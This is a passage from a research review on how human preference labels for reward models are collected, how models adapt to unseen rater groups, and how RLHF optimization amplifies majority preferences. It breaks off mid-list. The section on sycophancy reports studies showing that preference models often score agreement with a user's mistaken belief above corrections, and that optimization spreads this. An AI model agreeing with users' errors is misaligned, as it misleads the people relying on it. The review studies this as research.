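A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared which chatbot answers clinicians and laypeople chose. However, there is good evidence that clinicians often disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

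Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or was random. Replacing one set of physicians with another might therefore change many individual labels without making the pool noticeably stricter.

Another of their results supports giving raters the missing facts. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without uncertainty, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20% to about 39%. When the medical question had no settled answer, the odds were essentially unchanged (1.01 times). But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The missing information was also about the patient, so the result doesn't show how laypeople would respond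 if given medical knowledge they lacked.

Seniority is another way to divide physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares a group of 90, mostly residents (doctors still in training), with a group of 45, mostly fully qualified attending physicians. Each group made 82,500 decisions on the same responses by Chinese medical models, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. Researchers could train a model on the junior group's decisions and test it on the senior group's. But the physicians judged each response on its own, so the result would apply only indirectly to preference models.

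### Programmers, crowd votes and correct code

The search also found no recent comparison of programmers with non-programmers as raters of chatbots' code. But a computer can check whether code works, so researchers can compare a crowd's preferences with the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison possible with Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for preference models.

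One part of PPE contains 16,038 votes by Arena visitors. The other contains pairs of responses from the same language model, one correct and one incorrect, to problems in general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. The table shows accuracy on both parts for three preference models and for a simple rule that always picks the longer response:

| | Crowd's choice | Correct answer | Crowd's choice, code | Correct code |
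|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 59.8% | 46% | 61.4% | 31% |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 63.5% | 44% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 66.9% | 68% |

The length rule predicts the crowd's votes on code better than OffsetBias does, but the rule picks the correct program only 31% of the time. Always picking the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time, more often than any system tested except OffsetBias. A developer choosing between InternLM2 and OffsetBias would choose differently depending on whether the test used votes or working code.

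The two abilities are related, though. Athene does well on both, and the correlation between the two accuracies is about 0.5 across the 15 preference models and AI judges with published results on both parts. The results also don't show that voters prefer broken code, because the votes and the correctness tests use different prompts and responses. On many Arena questions, both programs may work, and the longer one may come with a more useful explanation. Having programmers and non-programmers judge the pairs with known answers would show how often each group picks the wrong program.

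In the earlier experiment that trained a chatbot on each of nine preference models' choices, Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on crowd votes better predicted which preference model would produce a popular chatbot. This is a good reason to use crowd votes if the goal is popularity. But Arena visitors also judged the finished chatbots, so the result doesn't show which preference model would be best for programmers.

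### Which pool should supply the labels?

For questions with a checkable answer, labels should come from automatic tests where they exist and from experts otherwise. Non-experts are cheaper, and their errors partly cancel out when their labels are combined. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But majority voting helps only when most people would get the answer right. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If a widespread misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so adding raters makes the labels worse.

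On matters of taste, the preferences of the people who will use the system should count for more than experts' preferences. A preference model trained on the choices of creative writing graduates could push a chatbot towards prose that most of its users find harder to follow. The case for using experts is that they agree with each other more, which makes their preferences easier to learn, and that they may notice faults that would bother ordinary readers only after many stories. Studying long-term use would test whether experts notice such faults early better than asking readers to choose once between two excerpts.

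Medical advice and code for other people to use need judgments from both experts and non-experts. Physicians can judge whether advice is safe, and patients whether they understand it and would follow it. Tests can check whether a program runs, programmers can judge whether it will be easy to maintain, and users can say whether it does what they wanted. Collecting these judgments separately keeps a clear explanation from making up for a dangerous dose. The main objection is that someone still has to decide how to combine them. One reasonable rule is to reject unsafe or incorrect responses first, then let users' preferences decide among the rest. Because physicians disagree, even the first step will sometimes need a vote.

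## Adapting a preference model to a group it has not seen

When a test shows that a preference model is less accurate for a group it has not seen, the surest remedy is to recruit people from that group and retrain the model. But nobody can recruit from every group, and even fine-tuning a model for one country, as Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization does, takes hundreds of comparisons from that country. Few-shot adaptation needs only a handful of judgments from each new person.

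Unlike recruiting, adaptation can also exceed the agreement ceiling, which limits only models that give everyone the same scores. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, a model that has information about the person judging can correctly predict the choices of both the 70% and the 30%.

### Shared features and personal weights

Low-rank preference models assume that people care about the same few qualities but weigh them differently. The model gives each response several scores, its features φ(x, y), and each person has a list of weights, w. A person's overall score for a response is

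r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many raters and record who made each one.
2. Learn the features and every rater's weights together, by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss with each rater's own weights in it: −log σ(w · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))).
3. Freeze the features. When a newcomer arrives, collect a few comparisons and minimize the same loss by changing only the newcomer's w.
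4. Score responses for the newcomer with the new weights.

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, whose weights add up to 1. (In practice, the training algorithm finds the features, and they may not match anything with a name.) A newcomer judges four pairs of responses. In each pair, one response scores 2 points higher on detail and the other 2 points higher on warmth. The newcomer picks the warmer response in three of the four pairs.

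If w₁ is the weight on detail, the warmer response leads by 2(1 − w₁) − 2w₁, or 2 − 4w₁. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of picking the warmer response is 75%, which requires a lead of log 3, or 1.10. So w₁ is 0.23, and the weight on warmth is 0.77.

In a new pair, response C scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while D scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth. With equal weights, C leads by 2.0 to 1.5, and the model gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. With the newcomer's weights, D leads by 1.77 to 1.45, and the model gives D a 58% chance.

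Four judgments are weak evidence. Someone with no preference between detail and warmth would pick the warmer response all four times by chance in 1 case out of 16, and the fit would then put all the weight on warmth. To guard against this, some methods penalize large weights, and others start from typical weights and change them only slightly.

A developer who is worried about a group can also fit one w to the judgments of several of its members. Twenty nurses who each make five comparisons supply 100, which is plenty for estimating a few weights. The estimate for each new nurse could then start from these weights instead of the whole pool's.

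Fitting new weights does not help if the features don't capture what the group cares about. If no rater in training cared whether a reply was religious, the model may give a religious reply and a similar secular one the same features. The two replies then get the same score whatever w is, even if w is fitted to many judgments from new religious raters. The developer would have to retrain the features with data from the group.

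### LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by randomly splitting 1,286 PRISM participants into 643 "seen" people, who supplied the training data, and 643 "unseen" people. The features came from a single layer added to an existing preference model. With just under four comparisons from each unseen person, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of their other choices, compared with 61.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the same preference model.

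Ten points is a surprisingly large gain from four comparisons. In the same paper, LoRe gained only 2 to 6 points on judgments of Reddit summaries, even with 50 comparisons from each new rater.

The PRISM gain also disappeared when another team repeated the experiment. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.1% for LoRe on unseen people and 64.2% for the Bradley-Terry model. The team was promoting a rival method, so it had less reason to optimize LoRe. But its Bradley-Terry model also scored 3 points higher than the original study's, so a weak baseline probably explains part of the original gain. It would be unwise to rely on the 71% until someone explains the difference between the two studies.

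Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, looks for a better starting point for the weights. It rehearses adaptation during training:

1. Take one training participant and set aside 90% of that person's comparisons.
2. Starting from the shared initial weights, adjust them by one small step to fit the remaining 10%.
3. Measure the loss on the 90%.
4. Change the initial weights and the features so that the loss after such a step is lower, and repeat with other participants.

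This reached 64.9% on unseen people, 0.7 points above the Bradley-Terry model. It reached 65.2% with a newer base model. Cai and colleagues give no Bradley-Terry result for that base, so the extra 0.3 points may come from the base model rather than from adaptation.

Their results also suggest that there is so little to gain from adaptation because the Bradley-Terry model was already almost as accurate on PRISM participants it hadn't trained on (64.2%) as on those it had (64.3%).

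### Choosing the questions to ask

When a newcomer answers only a few questions, the choice of questions matters. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, also fits personal weights to shared features, but it chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. Those answers are consistent with a range of weights, so PReF generates two responses for which the predicted preference varies most across that range. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

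The researchers also tried PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 30 comparisons, and the researchers used the first 15 to set that volunteer's weights. The last 15 compared GPT-4o's usual answer with a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%). Encouragingly, the features worked for real people even though they came from AI-simulated users.

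The study lacks an important control because it did not show volunteers an answer adapted to somebody else. If that answer also beat GPT-4o's usual answer 67% of the time, the adapted answers would just be better in general.

### Leaving out one simulated rater at a time

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a leave-one-group-out test by using existing preference models as raters, eight for one dataset and ten for another. Because these raters usually agreed, the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three differed from the majority. They trained their own model on the judgments of all but one rater, gave it 50 judgments from the rater left out, and repeated this for each rater.

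Their model of features and weights matched or clearly beat an unadapted model in most cases. Each stand-in was a preference model that had learned from many people's judgments, so leaving one out is more like leaving out a group than a person. But the groups who made those judgments are unknown, and a preference model's ratings are more consistent than a real group's.

In another experiment, the researchers invented 500 held-out users who liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten judgments from each user, the model with features and weights predicted their preferences correctly about 70% of the time. Adapting only the final layer of a standard preference model to each user worked no better than leaving the model unadapted. The standard model was trained without records of who made each judgment, and it had apparently not learned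 the features on which people differ. Developers who may want to adapt a model later should therefore keep those records from the start.

### Inferring preferences from past choices

Other methods give the model a person's past choices as input instead of changing its weights. Group Preference Optimization, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a small transformer on many groups to predict a group's preferences from a few known ones. The transformer can then do this for a new group without further training. Zhao and colleagues tested it on groups left out of training, which is the right kind of test, but they used answers to opinion surveys rather than choices between chatbot responses.

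SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, turns a person's past choices into a written persona. A language model guesses why the person made each choice and keeps the explanations that best predict some of their other choices. It then writes a short persona from those explanations and picks a few informative examples. A language model acting as judge, or a fine-tuned preference model, receives the persona and examples with each new comparison.

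The improvement seems to come mostly from the examples. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on PRISM was 54.4% with no information about the person, 53.8% with the persona and 57.8% with the examples. The personas also reflected the participants only loosely. An AI checker matched 56% of them to what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot, but it also matched 46 to 47% of them to a randomly chosen participant.

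In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a new persona and scoring criteria for every conversation, because people may want different things in different situations. They train it first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for picking the right response and for writing criteria that match the person's stated preferences. The model can also score each response several times and average the results, basing some of the scores on the preferences of similar people.

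The table shows how accurately these methods predicted the choices of unseen PRISM participants. The unadapted model is a Bradley-Terry model from the same study, trained on other people's choices. "Filtered" refers to the contested, personal comparisons that Ryan and colleagues selected.

| Method | Test data | Unadapted model | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, original study | PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% |
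| LoRe, repeated | PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Group Preference Optimization | PRISM | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | PRISM | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Group Preference Optimization | PRISM, filtered | 64.3% | 56.5% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned, 8B | PRISM, filtered | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned, 70B | PRISM, filtered | 63.5% | 64.0% |
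| P-GenRM, 8B | PRISM, filtered | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 8B, average of 24 scores | PRISM, filtered | 63.3% | 68.1% |

Apart from the original LoRe result, only P-GenRM gains more than a point. Group Preference Optimization looks poor on the filtered data partly because the Bradley-Terry model it is measured against also trained on all the comparisons that the filter removed.

The best P-GenRM result averages 16 scores based on the person's own choices and 8 based on similar people's. Using only the 8 scores from similar people lowered accuracy to 57.7%, well below that of the unadapted model. Relying on the most similar people in the existing pool may therefore work poorly for a group that is absent from it.

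### Descriptions, stated preferences and judgments

A developer can learn about someone new by asking who they are, asking what they want or watching what they choose. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared similar kinds of information on a set of toxicity ratings. The survey answers included which forums a rater used and whether they thought toxic content was a problem. The table gives the average error, on a scale from 0 to 4, for the best system and for Mistral, a language model given the information in its prompt.

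| Information about the rater | Best system | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Past ratings | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Demographics helped least in both systems, but small differences in these results are unreliable. Extra information should not make predictions worse, yet adding survey answers to past ratings raised the best system's error from 0.66 to 0.69.

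Jaggi and colleagues also replaced raters' real demographics with guesses based on the raters' other answers. Some of the guesses were hardly better than chance, yet the error rose by no more than 0.02 in three of the four systems they tested. The other answers therefore already contained most of the information that demographics contributed.

*Beyond Demographics* supports the same conclusion. Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving their model an ID number for each rater improved its predictions for known raters much more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. Adding those four attributes to the ID hardly improved the predictions further. The model can learn about an ID only from the judgments attached to it, so the comparison is effectively between demographics and past judgments. An ID is therefore useless for a new rater who hasn't judged anything yet.

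For choices between chatbot answers, the P-GenRM paper has the most direct comparison. OpenAI's o3 model predicted PRISM participants' choices with different information in its prompt:

- 62.4% with nothing about the person
- 63.3% with demographics
- 64.2% with the person's own instructions for how an AI should behave
- 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices
- 66.2% with the persona, the instructions and the person's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality matter

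The order is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues used only 15% of the data for this comparison, so one-point differences mean little. In the SynthesizeMe experiments, demographics lowered the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 54.4% to 53.9%.

Demographic prompting can also do harm. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of some group. They compared the models' spread of ratings with that of real raters from the group. Without the instruction, the models were usually closest to white and college-educated raters. In chat-trained models, the instruction moved ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, though the average over groups changed little. The effect was strongest for offensiveness,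 where naming two attributes at once made it worse.

If a test shows that a model serves a minority group badly, telling the model which group the user belongs to may widen the gap. The study covered ratings of single texts, not comparisons, but its result is still a good reason to check the effect on real members of the group before doing this.

Asking people what they want avoids stereotypes, but the model has to act on the answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well 24 preference models and AI judges do this. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, then four versions of the request, each suited to one response. One version might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community workshop.

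The best model preferred the suitable response in 70.0% of pairs. No model picked the best of the four responses more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the ranking. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

Language models wrote everything in RMGAP, so its correct answers are not real people's choices. Its prompts also state preferences more plainly than real users often do.

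The PReF paper compares stated preferences with judgments, using simulated PRISM participants. Answers based on the instructions participants had written for their ideal chatbot beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat ordinary answers 76.7% of the time after five judgments and 80.2% after ten. This comparison favors PReF, because AI simulations of the participants supplied the judgments and an AI judge picked the winners.

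These studies suggest spending most of the effort on collecting people's judgments. Also asking them what they want takes little extra effort, and using both seems to work better than using either alone. Demographics are most useful for deciding whom to recruit.

### New people from familiar groups

Most of these tests are poorly suited to this question because they chose the unseen people at random. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues split PRISM participants at random, and Ryan and colleagues balanced their split only by how many comparisons people had made. If a group has 20 members in PRISM, a random split has less than a one-in-a-million chance of putting all 20 in the unseen half. The "unseen" users in these studies are therefore new members of familiar groups, as in a random-rater fold.

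The theory has the same restriction. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its expected loss in the whole population. For a given model and many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((A/n + B) / m),

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. A measures how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. As with the design effect, extra raters therefore help more than extra comparisons from the same raters. But the proof assumes that raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. If a group had no chance of being recruited, the formula gives no assurance about its members, even with a million raters.

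A group-disjoint split would fix this. It adds adaptation to the earlier test with nurses:

1. Train the features once without any nurses and once, as a control, on an equally large mixture that includes other nurses but not the test nurses. For the first model, choose settings such as the number of features without using nurses' data.
2. Divide each test nurse's conversations into some for adaptation and some for testing.
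3. Measure both models' accuracy on the test conversations, before and after fitting each nurse's weights to ten judgments.

Here is a possible result, with invented numbers:

| | Before adaptation | After ten judgments |
|---|---|---|
| **Features trained without nurses** | 60% | 65% |
| **Features trained with nurses** | 64% | 66% |

The group gap falls from 4 points to 1 after adaptation, so features learned from other people capture most of what nurses care about. If the gap stayed at 4 points, the features would be missing something nurses care about, and the developer would need nurses in the training data. The top row alone could be misleading, because ten judgments might improve predictions for anyone by 5 points.

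Researchers could rerun the published methods on PRISM this way, but they would need to check whose ratings trained the base model. LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling build their features on an existing preference model, so if that model was trained partly on nurses' ratings, nurses would not be a held-out group.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another response to a gap is to train for the group that the model serves worst. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) minimizes the highest loss of any group, rather than the average loss, by giving more weight during training to groups with high losses. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) learns separate preference models for different groups, then trains the chatbot to raise whichever group's score is lowest.

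Both can help a small group that is in the data. For an absent group, there is a guarantee only if its judgments are a mixture of the known groups' judgments. Its loss is then a weighted average of theirs, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The guarantee doesn't cover a group with tastes that the known groups don't share.

Suppose the model was trained on two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 60% of the other prefer response A to B. With ordinary training, the model predicts the average, 70%. With worst-group training, it predicts 60%, because the second group has the higher loss and predicting 60% minimizes that loss.

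| Share of the group preferring A | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Known group, 80% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Known group, 60% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Absent group, 10% | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Absent group, 95% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Worst-group training keeps the loss of both known groups at or below 0.67. But the loss is 0.88 for an absent group in which only 10% prefer A, and the model still scores A higher than B. If 95% of the absent group prefer A, worst-group training gives worse predictions than ordinary training. Whether it helps an absent group depends on that group's opinions, which the developer doesn't know. The ensemble in which Lerner and colleagues gave each known group an equal vote has the same limitation.

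As with worst-group accuracy, the group with the highest loss may just be the one whose members disagree most. If so, giving that group extra weight may achieve little.

Meta Reward Modeling applies a similar idea to individuals, by giving more weight to the training participants who are hardest to predict. This raised average accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of unseen people only from 37.2% to 37.9%. These low figures are hard to interpret, because if the model predicted each person's choices 65% of the time and each person had ten test comparisons, chance alone would bring average accuracy in the bottom tenth down to about 37%.

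## What the test can show about pluralistic alignment

A group gap has several possible causes, and each needs its own check. If leaving nurses out of training lowers a model's accuracy on nurses' preferences by only half a point, nurses may want what everyone else wants, or the candidate responses may not have differed in ways that nurses care about.

### Small gaps and large gaps

| Result | Possible explanation | What would decide it |
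|---|---|---|
| Small gap | The group shares the pool's preferences | A model trained only on the group does no better than one trained on an equally large random sample |
| Small gap | The candidate responses are too alike | A gap opens when responses express different values |
| Small gap | The raters choose almost at random | They often change their answers when they see a comparison again |
| Small gap | The grouping is too coarse | A gap opens when researchers split the group |
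| Small gap | The rest of the pool outvotes the group | A model trained only on the group does much better |
| Large gap | The group holds opposed values | The gap remains on shared prompts, after raters learn any facts they lacked |
| Large gap | The group raised different topics | The gap closes when the training sets match on topics |
| Low accuracy compared with other groups | The raters are hard to predict | Accuracy stays low even when the model trains on the group |

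A small gap justifies ignoring a group only if its members share the pool's preferences. The gap can also be small because the grouping is too coarse, which is easy to overlook. Suppose retired teachers like longer answers than the average rater does, and retired engineers like shorter ones. Adding both to the pool leaves its average preference for length unchanged, so the gap for "older raters" is close to zero even though neither subgroup agrees with the pool.

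Raters who are hard to predict can't produce a large group gap by themselves, because both models are tested on the same raters. They can only make accuracy lower for one group than for another.

In datasets like PRISM, people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that such raters reward agreement with their own beliefs more than independent raters would. If so, a model trained without a group could also fail on that group partly because it hasn't learned to agree with the group's mistakes. Having other people judge the same answers would help to test this.

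### Why including a group may not help it

Suppose a pool has 900 raters from a majority and 100 from a minority. The two groups disagree on 30% of comparisons, and people side with their own group 80% of the time. When the majority prefers response A and the minority prefers B, 720 majority raters and 20 minority raters choose A, so A wins by 740 votes to 260. If majority raters replace the 100 minority raters, A wins by 800 to 200. The preference model scores A higher in both cases.

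| Model trained on | Accuracy on the minority, groups agree | Accuracy on the minority, groups opposed | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 majority and 100 minority raters | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 1,000 majority raters | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Minority raters only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The group gap is zero, yet the model is 18 points less accurate on the minority than it could be. The gap measures only the effect of exclusion, so the shortfall appears only in the bottom row, as in the earlier example with nurses.

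A 10% minority can change which response scores higher only where the majority is almost evenly split. Even if every minority rater prefers B, A still wins if at least 55.6% of the majority prefer A. Including the minority in the training data can also have a smaller effect that does not show up in accuracy but would if the loss were reported too. In the example, the mixed model predicts 74% support for A and the majority-only model predicts 80%, so the average loss on minority raters is 1.14 with the mixed model and 1.33 with the majority-only model.

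In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. They varied the ratio of the two groups in the pool and trained a single preference model at each ratio. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows accuracy on test raters drawn in the same proportions as the pool.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority | Weighted average |
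|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

With a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority raters, the model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, even though minority raters had supplied part of the training data. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this. With equal numbers, one model predicted both groups' preferences fairly well, so those preferences must have been partly compatible, and training on the unbalanced pool failed to take advantage of that.

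Chakraborty and colleagues didn't train a model without the minority. Even if such a model had scored only 35%, the group gap at 10:1 would be 7 points, a quarter of the 28-point difference between the 10:1 and 1:1 models.

### What one score learns from mixed preferences

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the preference model isn't given, such as who the rater is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is not a simple majority vote when there are more than two responses. If raters compare every pair equally often, a response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

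Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

- A beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, so its average is 60%.
- B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%.
- C gets 40% against A and nothing against B, so its average is 20%.

The model scores B highest because B is acceptable to everyone, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Leaving out the minority would put A first, so the minority does change the outcome here. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of social choice that Borda count favors such compromises over responses that divide people, and that critics think it rewards blandness.

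Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. According to the same survey, this amounts to ranking responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A then wins both of its contests, and the order is A, B, C with or without the minority. A group gap can therefore depend on whether the developer kept the individual votes.

Which response comes first can also depend on near-copies. If we add a fourth response that everyone in both groups ranks immediately below A, A's average rises to 73% and B's falls to 60%. A then comes first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors.

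Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users don't need the information, lose 1 unit of well-being each by reading it, and vote against mentioning it, while the other 20% vote for it. If those 20% gain 20 units each, mentioning the grant raises average well-being by 3.2 units. If they gain only 1 unit each, it lowers the average by 0.6 units, but the vote is the same.

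Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average well-being from comparisons alone. A leave-one-group-out test has the same limitation, because it counts a wrong prediction about tone as heavily as one about whether a student can afford college.

One method predicts a range of scores for each response and calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that the response explains. On a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, one version of the method had an r² of 0.89 and 0.77 on the two parts separately, and 0.53 on both combined. A developer could check whether adding a rater group also lowers r². This might reveal a disagreement that the group gap misses because the majority wins either way.

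### How optimization enlarges a small error

Suppose that 48% of a full population prefers response A to B, but 52% of a pool that lacks one group does. The preference model's error is only 4 points. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the earlier formula for a tuned chatbot to such a vote. If a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability after training is proportional to

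(original probability) × p^β,

where β is again the strength of optimization. (They write the exponent as 1/β because their β measures the penalty for drifting from the original model.) They report that typical settings correspond to a β between 10 and 100. With β = 10, a vote of 80 to 20 turns into a chatbot that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

| Share of the vote for A | How often the chatbot gives A, β = 10 | β = 100 |
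|---|---|---|
| 48% (full population) | 31% | 0.03% |
| 52% (one group missing) | 69% | 99.97% |

These figures assume that the original chatbot gave A and B equally often and that training reaches its theoretical optimum, so real effects are probably smaller. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the original chatbot never writes a response, no reward can make the tuned chatbot write it. Recruiting religious raters therefore achieves little if the original chatbot never gives a religious reply.

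The best experimental evidence for this kind of growth concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public preference models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

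They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the preference model favored agreement and rarer on the others. According to their theory, weak optimization makes any trait of a response more common if responses that have it score higher on average. A style that the pool likes should therefore spread even if a group absent from the pool dislikes it.

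A limited search found no experiment that tracks a left-out group's satisfaction as optimization gets stronger. Chakraborty and colleagues come closest, but the minority they studied was included in the pool, where the majority outnumbered it 10 to 1. They tuned chatbots on a single preference model trained on each such pool and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the untuned chatbot. On three datasets, the tuned chatbots won 54 to 56% of the time by the majority's standards but 45 to 46% by the minority's, so tuning seems to have made the answers slightly worse for the minority. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, but the pattern was the same on all three datasets. Training for the worse-off group raised the minority's figures to between 56 and 60% without lowering the majority's.

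Slocum and colleagues propose separating two goals that the usual penalty combines: staying close to the original model and keeping answers varied. With the right setting, an 80 to 20 vote produces answers in the same ratio, apart from the effect of the original model's leanings. In practice, quality fell before they reached that setting, so they recommend a compromise. The method can also preserve only the disagreement among raters in the pool, so an absent group's opinions would still be missing.

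### The test and the three forms of pluralism

Steerable pluralism is the easiest of the three to test with held-out groups. The earlier adaptation test with nurses shows whether a model can adopt an unfamiliar group's preferences from a few judgments. Researchers could instead give the model a description of the group's perspective. A model that changes its answers when told about a group may only be following a stereotype, so researchers must check its predictions against choices made by real members.

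For distributional pluralism, researchers should measure calibration within the left-out group instead of accuracy. They should also check the finished chatbot, because optimization can destroy a good match to the group's spread of opinion. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores several sampled answers against each other. The standard version pushes the chatbot towards the majority's answer even when the reward is meant to match a population's spread of opinion.

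The test is least useful for Overton pluralism, which requires a response to cover the range of reasonable views. Predicting which of two responses a group prefers doesn't show whether either one includes that group's view. A better test would ask members of the held-out group whether a response presents their position fairly. Wu and Bodhwani identified 29 studies that specify both a form of pluralism and the people whose views define success. Only four address Overton pluralism, and none of those reports results by country or subgroup.

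### Representing disagreement without group labels

Pairwise calibrated ensembles replace the single score with several reward functions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues require that, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of functions that score A higher should match the share of people who prefer A. The method needs data on how people split on each pair, but not on who they are or which groups they belong to.

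In the earlier example with a 10% minority, 74% of the full pool preferred A on opposed comparisons, against 80% without the minority. In an ensemble of 50 functions, 37 should therefore favor A with the minority in the pool and 40 without it, so the minority changes the ensemble's split even though the majority's choice still wins.

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in rounds. Each round trains a new reward function on the calibration error that remains, then adds it to the weighted mixture. They prove that the number of functions needed grows no faster than 1 divided by the acceptable error, so a small ensemble can be enough. In their experiments, ensembles predicted how people split better than the best possible single ranking did.

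The ensemble can serve each form of pluralism in a different way. Developers can train a chatbot on each function in the ensemble, then show users the answers from all the chatbots, let users choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to its function's weight.

However, the functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B on one prompt and between C and D on another. The people who like A may also like C, or they may like D. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so we can't learn from the ensemble which is true. We also can't learn from it which functions suit the minority, only 20% of whom prefer A in the example.

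Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme functions without losing too much calibration. The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. At one of the proof's stricter settings, if even the best single function disagrees with a random rater 30% of the time, a function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with raters more than 90% of the time. A more aggressive filter could remove functions that represent small groups with unusual tastes, since those functions also disagree with most people.

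### Building groups from public statistics

Demographic Pluralism takes the opposite approach and starts from group labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use it to predict how a country's people would answer a survey question, without training on any survey answers:

1. A language model picks the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
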